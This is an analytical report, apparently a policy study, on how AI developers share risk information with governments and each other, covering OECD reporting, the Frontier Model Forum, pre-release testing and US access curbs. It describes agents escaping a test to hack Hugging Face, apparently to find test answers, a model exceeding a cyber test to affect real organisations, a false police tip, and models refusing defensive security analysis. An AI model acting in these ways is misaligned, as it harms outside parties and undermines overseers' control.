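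According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the questions follow the eleven actions and cover a company's practices and policies in areas such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. The OECD publishes the companies' answers.

A company can answer a question about its practices without disclosing particular dangers. The invented company whose unreleased model could help someone grow a virus might truthfully answer that it tests for biological risks and has a procedure for telling the authorities, without having to mention the virus.

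The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the nineteen organisations that reported in the first batch. They included the leading developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven large Japanese firms also reported, among them NTT, Fujitsu and SoftBank, as did a Canadian telecoms company and a preparatory school. Meta, Amazon and xAI did not report, nor did any Chinese developer. Mistral and Cohere were also absent, although their home countries, France and Canada, belong to the G7.

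The high participation of Japanese firms is the best evidence that the process had any effect, since Japan started it. The exercise probably revealed little about the four leading developers, because each had already published a safety framework. Readers may have learned more about companies such as NTT, whose AI safety work gets far less attention abroad.

The OECD argues that the reports give outsiders a benchmark and let companies learn from each other. A shared set of questions does make comparison easier. Without one, METR had to read twelve differently organised safety frameworks to find out which contained a threshold.

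But no one seems to check the answers. The OECD publishes and analyses them, but its descriptions of the process mention no audit. The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says that participants reported several internal benefits, which is encouraging but self-reported.

The first round eventually brought 25 reports. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), the OECD's analysis, covers 20 organisations. The second version of the questionnaire is also open to companies that supply or use advanced AI, so the number of reports could rise considerably without any more frontier developers taking part. Reports that reached the OECD by 1 September 2026 count towards its next review.

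The code is now, in effect, a pledge with public reporting, but a weak one, because the OECD only encourages companies to update their reports each year. A developer that found the questions awkward could stop reporting. The answers describe general practice and appear on no fixed schedule, so a government could not use them as a warning.

### A warning system for six companies

The Frontier Model Forum passes on warnings. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023, days after promising the White House that they would set up or join such a forum. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. According to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, membership was limited to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models and show a strong commitment to safety.

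The members signed an agreement on sharing information in March 2025, twenty months after the launch. The Forum's experts and lawyers had needed about a year to define its scope and set up legal protections. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* names three kinds of information that members may share:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards;
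- threats, such as groups trying to steal or manipulate a model;
- dangerous capabilities, including help with biological or nuclear weapons, hacking, and acting without human control.

Suppose Google's testers find a prompt that makes several companies' models explain how to culture a pathogen. Google can send the prompt to the other five companies, whose engineers can test it on their own models and adjust their filters. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine uses that the agreement permits, including evaluations, safeguards and safety research. A recipient may not use what it learns to make its product more competitive.

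Members say they have used the agreement. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from February 2026, mentions shared collections of jailbreaks and reports that the exchanges helped firms improve their security. It gives no example of a company fixing a flaw because another had warned it. Secrecy is a fair reason for that, since attackers could use a published jailbreak, but outsiders have only the members' word that the exchanges helped.

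This is still the best result on the information test among the bodies in this section. The information is non-public, it concerns real dangers, and competitors can act on it. The agreement probably accounts for much of the sharing, because companies would have been nervous about sending each other such material without a legal structure. However, the agreement is voluntary, so a member could keep a dangerous finding to itself without breaking it.

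Governments do not receive the information through the Forum. In February 2026 it planned to build further channels to them "as needed", and in May it was still exploring what kind of sharing with governments would be appropriate. Its director, Chris Meserole, told a US House committee in June that many developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

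Meserole also argued that the hacking skills of the latest models should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on a standard programming test would rise from about 60 percent to 87 percent within a year or so, and Anthropic's Mythos scored 93. Meserole concluded that existing channels need strengthening. But the forecast was public, so officials could have read it without any channel, though some may have lacked staff who understood what it meant.

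Because the Forum is an industry body, academics and civil society groups also have no vote on what counts as a dangerous capability. Developers outside the six, including xAI, Mistral and every Chinese company, do not get the warnings, although the Forum wants to extend the arrangement to other frontier developers. If a jailbreak works on a Chinese model that millions of people have downloaded, the six can protect their own products and leave that model vulnerable.

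The Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from legal duties to report. It warned in a May paper that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to notify a regulator. That is probably true, and aviation safety schemes protect people who report their own mistakes for the same reason. But six companies could then all know of a near miss without any regulator knowing. A better rule might protect companies from punishment for sharing a finding, but still require them to report serious incidents.

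### How far may competitors cooperate?

Companies that share warnings are still rivals, and competition law limits what they may agree on. American courts usually weigh the benefits of joint research or common technical standards against the harm to competition. They treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without considering their benefits. A pact to release AI models more slowly could closely resemble an agreement to limit output.

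On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Aware of the legal problem, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start.

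Six days later, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. The four named plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that their subscriptions are less valuable because the main rivals agreed to progress more slowly than they would under competition. They also cite as evidence a July statement in which senior staff of several laboratories asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

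The plaintiffs are challenging an alleged private agreement between companies to slow down. They do not object to a company that slows down on its own, or to companies that jointly ask Congress for rules or an exemption. The weak point of their case is proving that the agreement existed, since executives who voice the same opinion in public have not necessarily agreed to do anything. But a losing defendant would pay three times the damages, so even a doubtful claim gives a company's lawyers reason to keep executives from discussing the subject.

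The waiver has found little support in Washington. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said, as a personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley ruled out any exemption. The companies still took their request to Congress and federal regulators, and the administration dismissed it as digging a moat around their businesses (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

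Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver would imply (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). An article in Lawfare, a US law and security publication, goes further, proposing that Congress protect safety cooperation as it already protects the sharing of information about cyber threats.

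Guidance would be the easiest of these remedies, and companies currently lack it. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew the government's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. By July 2026 they were working on a replacement (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026)). Meserole had asked Congress for the same kind of clarity in June.

Antitrust law therefore limits the Forum, but more narrowly than the companies' request for a waiver implies. Six firms can warn each other about a jailbreak, but they would take a serious legal risk by agreeing not to release models above a certain level of ability. That kind of agreement would do the most to stop them racing each other.

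A regulator could remove much of that risk by supervising the agreement. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted a standards body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The companies now plan to create one without the government, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body would be modeled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers, and would certify auditors and set standards for testing and incident reports.

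The plan lacks the legal backing that FINRA has. US law requires brokers to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises its rules. The Supreme Court has shielded some joint rules in the securities industry from antitrust claims because of such supervision. An AI standards body without government oversight would have neither compulsory membership nor that protection.

The White House has itself brought competitors together. Its AI task force, of which Ferguson is a vice chair, got the six signatories of September's four-point plan to agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Each company made its pledge to the government rather than to its rivals, which probably makes the pledges harder to attack as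 a private deal between competitors.

### The United Nations

The UN has created the most inclusive bodies. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every member state can take part. The panel revives the French and Canadian idea of 2018. It assesses published research, covers only non-military AI, and cannot demand data from companies. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

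In its first report, the panel warned that the evidence governments need about AI may reach them too late for them to act (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The warning also applies to the panel itself, since scientists who work from published papers will usually learn about a new model's dangers after its developer does. Its reports could be more useful to governments that have no testing institute and would otherwise depend on the companies' own summaries.

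The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in 2027. In the week of the Geneva meeting, the UN launched a commission on using AI for good, in which heads of state sit with executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. The commission aims to widen access to AI and build trust in the technology, and has no role in regulation. The American and Chinese governments are absent. Civil society groups and academics are also absent, and they objected in an open letter that states and corporations should not shape AI governance alone.

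The case for these bodies is strongest for smaller countries. Most governments had no part in writing the G7's code, and none can join the Frontier Model Forum. At the UN, Rwanda can raise the dangers of a model that its hospitals use but no Rwandan official has tested. However, including every country means that all of them must be able to accept the text. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in Geneva that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible".

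Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy secretary-general of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, considers binding global frameworks essentially out of reach in the present political climate, according to Stokel-Walker's paraphrase. That would leave national rules that reach beyond their own borders and company policies that apply wherever users live. The nearest thing to a counterexample is the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, a binding treaty open to countries outside Europe, but it lets each government choose how to deal with private companies.

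If Lamanauskas is right, countries with large markets or their own AI developers will write the rules that matter, and other countries will have to accept them. Global bodies could still affect those rules through technical standards, which regulators and buyers often adopt. In 2025 the ITU approved a standard for benchmarking general-purpose models, and a Chinese state-backed research academy is leading work to turn it into a testing system.

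Arnaud Taddei, who chairs an ITU group on cybersecurity standards, complained in Geneva that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while China has planned and organised its participation. A small country without a testing institute could send an engineer to ITU meetings for much less than an embassy in Palo Alto costs. The engineer would help decide how to measure a model's abilities, but a developer could still release a model that got a bad result.

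## What do companies tell governments directly about the risks of their models?

The leading American AI companies let government testers in the United States and Britain examine many of their models before release. Both governments have probably learned more from this testing than from companies' voluntary warnings, and companies have fixed safeguards because of the testers' findings. The arrangement has done much less to give governments prompt news of accidents inside the companies. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company, which detected the attack itself. Philadelphia police heard about a false tip from an Anthropic model 81 days after the model sent it.

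### How a government tests a company's model

The American testing institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Like Britain's AI Security Institute, it relies on companies' consent, so it starts work with a developer by agreeing on which models it will see and when, and how each side will protect the other's secrets.

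The company then gives the institute's staff access to the model, usually over a secure connection so that the weights stay on the company's servers. It may supply both the version the public will use, which has safeguards, and a version without them. Testers use the first to find out how easily someone could get dangerous help, and the second to find out the worst the model could do, since a determined user might get past the safeguards or a thief might steal the weights.

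Developers often hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, which only a government can offer. To judge a model's answer about a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know the correct answer, which most company staff may not know. A developer therefore has its own reason to take part, because it gets a check on its product that it could not get elsewhere.

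The institute reports its findings to the company in private. The company may add a filter, retrain the model, postpone the release or decide that the finding doesn't matter, and the institute cannot overrule it. The institute publishes its results last, if at all. In autumn 2024, for example, both institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they published their joint results four weeks after its release on 22 October. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, and the public has seen the results of only a few.

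### From Bletchley to the 2026 agreements

Joint testing of new models by governments and companies got its first international backing on 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley Park summit. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that a group of governments and leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, would work together on testing models before and after release. China was not in the group. The understanding was set out in a statement by the summit's chair, with no signatures, dates or list of models, so a company could put off any particular test without clearly breaking its word.

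Britain had little leverage over AI companies. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) note that the country has neither the United States' direct influence over the industry nor the EU's power over its market. Britain had also chosen to monitor risks through a new institute instead of regulating the development of frontier models.

Within months the companies were hesitating. In February 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that they wanted to know more about the British tests, including how long they would take and what would happen if the institute found a problem. In April Politico reported that most of the leading developers, including OpenAI and Meta, had not given the institute new models before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to do.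 Nick Clegg, then at Meta, objected that companies could not go through a separate procedure in every country.

Clegg's concern was reasonable, because a company may have only a few weeks before a launch when testing is possible, and it could not manage a dozen institutes asking for the same weeks. But in early 2024 the companies were mainly dealing with one institute, the one they had promised to work with.

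Two months later, Anthropic got around the problem by giving the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before release. The institute shared its results with its American counterpart under a memorandum between the two governments. In August 2024 the American institute signed its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it access to major new models before and after their release. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

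On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five. The prospect of compulsory review may have been part of the companies' motive. The announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering a compulsory review of models before release, prompted by Anthropic's Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware. Those reports can't have caused the agreements, which would have taken more than a day to negotiate. But the companies had known about Mythos for a month and could guess how the administration might respond.

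On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that rules out mandatory licensing of AI models and tells officials to design a voluntary review scheme instead of a compulsory one, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered". Developers of such models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Because the period ends when the first outside partners get the model, officials could see a model like Mythos before the companies invited to use it. But there is no minimum period, so a developer could offer the government two days.

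According to the law firm Pillsbury, the order also calls for protecting the developers' confidential information and intellectual property, and for safeguards against insider leaks. On 4 August the White House went over a draft of the scheme with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but it had no plans to publish the text, Fortune (2026) reported.

Keeping the tests secret makes sense, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, and an attacker could learn which skills worry the NSA. It's less clear why the public can't know how many days the government gets or who receives the results. Without that information, nobody outside the scheme can tell whether a company has followed it.

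### Safeguards that companies changed

The best evidence that these tests matter comes from two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user, and that it fixed them within one business day. The British institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to changes. Anthropic described similar work by both institutes on the filters that screen what users ask and what its models answer. One finding led Anthropic to redesign part of its filtering system instead of patching it.

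The companies wrote these accounts themselves and had a strong incentive to choose cases that ended well. But a company gains nothing by inventing a flaw in its own product, and the testers' report led directly to the repair. Cause and effect are clearer here than in any of Denmark's three named successes.

In each case the company supplied the model, and the government warned the company of something it hadn't known about that model. So the title of this section is slightly misleading as a description of the institutes' work, because companies tell the testers some things but mostly let them examine the models.

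Repairing a filter is also easier for a company than delaying a launch. There seems to be no public case of an institute's finding stopping a release, although a company might never announce one.

Tests without safeguards carry their own risks. In 2026 the British institute tested Mythos 5, a later version of Mythos, with its safeguards against hacking switched off. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left the internet connected, as was then its normal practice. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

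The institute published a report on 4 August, even though its own choices had contributed to the incident. An envoy hoping for a data centre would have found publishing such a report awkward. The institute no longer connects such tests to the internet by default. Anthropic published its analysis on 23 October, alongside an independent report. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor Anthropic has built, which blocks a model's attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person. The British finding was only part of the reason for building it, because Anthropic had also seen earlier incidents in its own tests.

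### Who could examine Mythos, and who could not

Britain's institute was among the few outside bodies able to test Mythos when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. The institute published results that month, including that the model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. Other governments could read those results and so had an independent assessment of the model.

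The United States had access through Anthropic's agreement with CAISI, which covered the company's major new models. *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (techyes, 2026) reports that the NSA and other American agencies also had the model, but this is only weak evidence because the source is an anonymous repost of a news article.

The testing agreement continued even though Anthropic and the US government were in open conflict. Tom's Hardware reported that the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in March after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Two lawsuits were still running in May. Contact between technical staff seems to have survived, which is surprising because a dispute like this would freeze most diplomatic relationships.

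The EU had to ask, and Commission officials planned to do so only at the end of May, in San Francisco. That put the EU weeks behind Britain, despite the EU's much larger market and its AI law.

Britain's main advantage was probably that it had a team ready. Its institute had been testing Anthropic's models since 2024, so the company knew the people and how they handled secrets. Britain also shared results with the United States. Another possible explanation is that the British institute cannot fine anyone, whereas the Commission both asks to study models and enforces the rules for them. A company may be more open with a tester that has no enforcement powers. If so, governments must choose between learning about a danger and being able to act on it, unless they keep testers separate from enforcers, as aviation accident investigators are separate from prosecutors.

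Anthropic also had a legitimate reason to keep the number of testers small. Unauthorised users had reportedly gained access to Mythos soon after the announcement, and each new group of testers increases the risk of a leak.

Other governments with agreements did not necessarily see Mythos early. Australia had signed its memorandum with Anthropic the same month, and its institute was not yet operating. Most countries had no agreement and learned about Mythos when the public did.

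By July, Anthropic may no longer have been able to decide alone who could use its most capable hacking models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) draws on a CNBC report that the administration was dictating which companies could use such models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. If the report is right, a foreign government that wanted to study one of these models would have to persuade Washington as well as the company, a problem the June order on foreign access had already shown.

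The five companies with which CAISI had announced agreements by May did not include Meta, Amazon or any foreign company. This matters less for Chinese models, because many of them are free to download. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it ran on its own computers without needing the company's help. But it could do that only after DeepSeek had released the models, when anyone else could run them too.

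### Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws

On 14 July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, which collects reports of software flaws, many of them found by AI, and helps get them fixed. It follows from the June executive order that set up the voluntary testing scheme. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA, run it with companies that choose to join.

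A bank that uses an AI model to find a weakness in a widely used program, for example, can report it to Gold Eagle, which uses AI to check whether somebody else has already reported it and to rank it by urgency. Gold Eagle forwards selected reports to VINCE, a website that a team at Carnegie Mellon University has run since 2020. According to the law firm K&L Gates, the bank and the program's maker can use VINCE to agree on a repair and on when to announce it. The firm's lawyers note that this second half of the process is well tested.

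Warnings also go to potential targets of attacks. The White House wants Gold Eagle to deliver "prioritized and actionable threat and remediation information" to government and private defenders, as quoted by the law blog Inside Privacy. WaterISAC, the information-sharing centre for American water utilities and a Gold Eagle participant, plans to pass relevant information to its members, according to its *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*. This may allow small utilities to benefit from frontier models they could not afford themselves.

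Gold Eagle does not require anyone to report or repair flaws. At its launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). K&L Gates warned that legal protection for companies sharing such information was then due to expire on 30 September and might not cover reports that pass through a university's website.

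Experts consulted a month later for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but saw some value in helping organisations decide which flaws to repair first. This ranking may be the most useful part, because finding flaws is no longer the hard step. By November, Anthropic's public list of flaws its models had found showed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

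Gold Eagle's information is about other people's software, so a developer can take part without revealing anything about its next model. According to SC Media, Anthropic has gone a little further by committing to give federal officials advance access to its threat intelligence, which can include details of how criminals try to use its models.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity problems when some of them escaped the test environment and reached the internet. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that over five days they broke into several outside computers and then into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. METR, which investigated with OpenAI's permission, later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

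Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and had to respond without help from OpenAI, whose agents had broken in. Its security staff first tried Anthropic's most capable public models, but these refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards treated the work as hacking. The staff then switched to a Chinese model from Z.ai, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). OpenAI publicly described the incident in the week of 20 July. About a week later, it acknowledged that the agents had also broken into several other companies' services, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

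A useful warning would have reached Hugging Face during the attack and told its staff who was behind it and how to stop it. OpenAI could not have sent one because it evidently was not watching its own test closely enough to notice the attack. So OpenAI failed first at monitoring and only then at communication.

It is less clear when any government learned of the break-in. OpenAI had a testing agreement with CAISI, but NIST's May description of these agreements lists evaluations, research and information-sharing, and does not mention notice of accidents. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he was sure OpenAI had meant no harm, but The Record noted that the case raised questions about what a company must disclose when its AI system accidentally causes damage.

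### The false tip in Philadelphia

The second case did less damage, but its dates are clearer. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved homicides. The model filled in the page's form, indicating that it might know something about a real murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story.

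Anthropic notified Philadelphia police on 7 October and told them it would publish a report on 9 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police then searched their records and found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. In a statement, the department reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve grieving families.

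The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times's *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). The full gap was closer to three months. It may include two separate delays, one before anybody at Anthropic noticed the tip and one before the company reported it. If Anthropic noticed only in late September, it reported the tip fairly quickly, and its main weakness was that it had not been checking what its model did on live websites. If it noticed in July, the delay in reporting is much harder to explain.

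The tip did no harm only because a police spam filter caught it. If it had got through and named somebody, detectives might have spent weeks investigating an innocent person before Anthropic called. On the information test, the notice was new to the police, but it came far too late for them to do anything except confirm that nothing had happened.

Some of the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) involved websites run by federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says it notified each agency directly and briefed the White House. The report does not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. That is a fair description, though the affected organisations might want to judge the impact for themselves, and *Police Furious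 After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) suggests the police saw it differently.

Testing before release would probably not have prevented either incident. Both happened while a company was running models for its own purposes, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had already been on sale for nine months. The agreements with CAISI and the British institute focus on a model's public release, so a company's own tests and internal work can go wrong without an outside tester there to see it.

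### Why testers learn more than ambassadors

An ambassador learns what a company's representatives decide to say, and they have a reason to protect its reputation. A testing institute can examine the model directly, although models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Testing requires staff who can design experiments in biology or hacking and tell a real result from a fluke. Denmark's foreign ministry planned in 2024 to hire one AI specialist, while Britain's institute has whole teams of them. A developer's engineers can discuss a failed safeguard with those teams without going through policy staff.

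Secure access lets companies safely reveal more about their models. Few developers would email officials proof that their unreleased model can plan an attack, but they will let testers discover this on a protected system, under an agreement about who sees the results. The agreement also lets the government use secret material in its tests without giving it to the company.

Testers also repeat the work for each major model, so they can compare its results with those of the last one. An institute notices at once when a developer that usually sends its models early stops doing so, even if the institute never says so publicly. France, by contrast, had three digital ambassadors in about a year, and each had to start by finding out whom to contact.

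Testers give up some independence for this access, because a company that dislikes a published finding can be slower to share its next model with them. They also see only what they are asked to test, whereas an ambassador can raise jobs, elections or child safety in one meeting and take up a complaint from any ministry at home.

The easiest improvement would be for companies and institutes to use their relationship for accidents as well. They already have named contacts, secure lines and confidentiality terms, and companies could also promise to report, within a few days, any incident in which a model harms somebody outside the company. The institute could then alert the people affected, including a foreign government or a police department that has never dealt with an AI developer. Even a voluntary promise could have saved weeks in Philadelphia once Anthropic knew.

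## What happens when a company's home government cuts off foreign access?

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's AI models. Anthropic complied the same evening, leaving the foreign organisations it had promised access waiting. The general public regained access to its model after 19 days. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had been offered access at the start of June but seems to have received it only in September.

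### Offers abroad

The models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were versions of one system. Anthropic gave Fable 5 strong safeguards against use in hacking and released it to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic reserved it for members of Project Glasswing.

Project Glasswing was just becoming international. On 2 June Anthropic confirmed that it would add 150 organisations in about 15 countries, including ENISA, according to CPO Magazine. Some foreign members, including providers of power, water and health care, already had Mythos when the order came, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. ENISA did not, because the two sides had yet to agree on how to keep the model secure in European hands, Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported.

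Also on 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary reviews. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that Anthropic was extending access to Europeans on the same day that Washington claimed first access.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm that Friday it received a letter from the Commerce Department with instructions to cut off access to them for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationalities in time, so it switched both models off for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

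The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Officials said in conversation that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

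According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the government feared that hostile actors could use such a jailbreak to reach the abilities the safeguards were meant to block. This fear was plausible, since Anthropic itself had called Mythos too dangerous for general release in April, and Fable 5 put the same abilities behind a set of filters. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, thought that a company that describes its product as a munition in every press release should expect a government to believe it.

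Anthropic replied that the Amazon technique unlocked very little. In the same tests, every other model it tried could write the exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and Anthropic's own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had also spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic was judging its own product, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to the other models can check the claim.

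Even if the danger was real, a ban by nationality was a strange remedy. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a foreign hospital lost a tool for protecting itself. The government may have chosen export controls because they were available. No federal law gave it a general power to recall an AI model, and Bove cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei had resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

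Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, wrote on X that he couldn't tell whether the motive was punishment or extreme hawkishness about security. No public evidence settles the question. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law that set out a clear and transparent procedure for doing so.

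### The G7 at Evian

G7 leaders met at Evian-les-Bains in France three days later. Three diplomats anonymously told Reuters, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, that several countries' representatives discussed wider access to American models with US officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at the opening dinner on 15 June. The diplomats said the discussions included a scheme for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. In its own statement, the White House mentioned only "an open line of communication with our allies" and a commitment to address the security concerns.

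The company executives joined the leaders two days later for a working lunch, where they discussed an American-led effort to coordinate global AI standards. The guests included Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Altman also met one-to-one with many heads of state, who told him that they wanted AI companies as dependable partners (Axios' *New global order* (2026)). It would have been hard for him to promise that, since Washington would soon ask OpenAI to restrict a release.

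Europeans were reluctant to press Trump openly. Before the lunch, The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported that they would probably avoid the dispute over Anthropic and lobby for Europe to count as a trusted partner. According to RUSI, the leaders did not discuss the order with Trump and the executives, and the meeting settled nothing. This is compatible with the diplomats' account that the useful conversation took place on the sidelines, with the minister who had issued the order.

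After the lunch, President Macron publicly called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but criticised their reaction as "strictly nationalist", Newsday reported. Many allies could agree with both points. They were asking for Mythos because they thought it was dangerous and wanted to find the flaws in their own systems before an attacker did.

The G7 leaders promised closer coordination in their joint statement and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The partner scheme was still under discussion when the meeting ended.

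### How the curbs ended

Anthropic was meanwhile negotiating with its own government. Its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to unnamed people quoted in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The outcome is better documented, because Bloomberg saw Lutnick's letter of 26 June. In it, he wrote that work on the risks had "yielded significant progress", and he allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners".

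The allies had been discussing the same phrase, but these partners were American. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the letter covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Foreign staff at those institutions and at Anthropic could also use the model (The Decoder, *Anthropic gets US approval to bring back Claude Mythos 5*). A French engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 while working for an approved American bank, but not while working for a French one.

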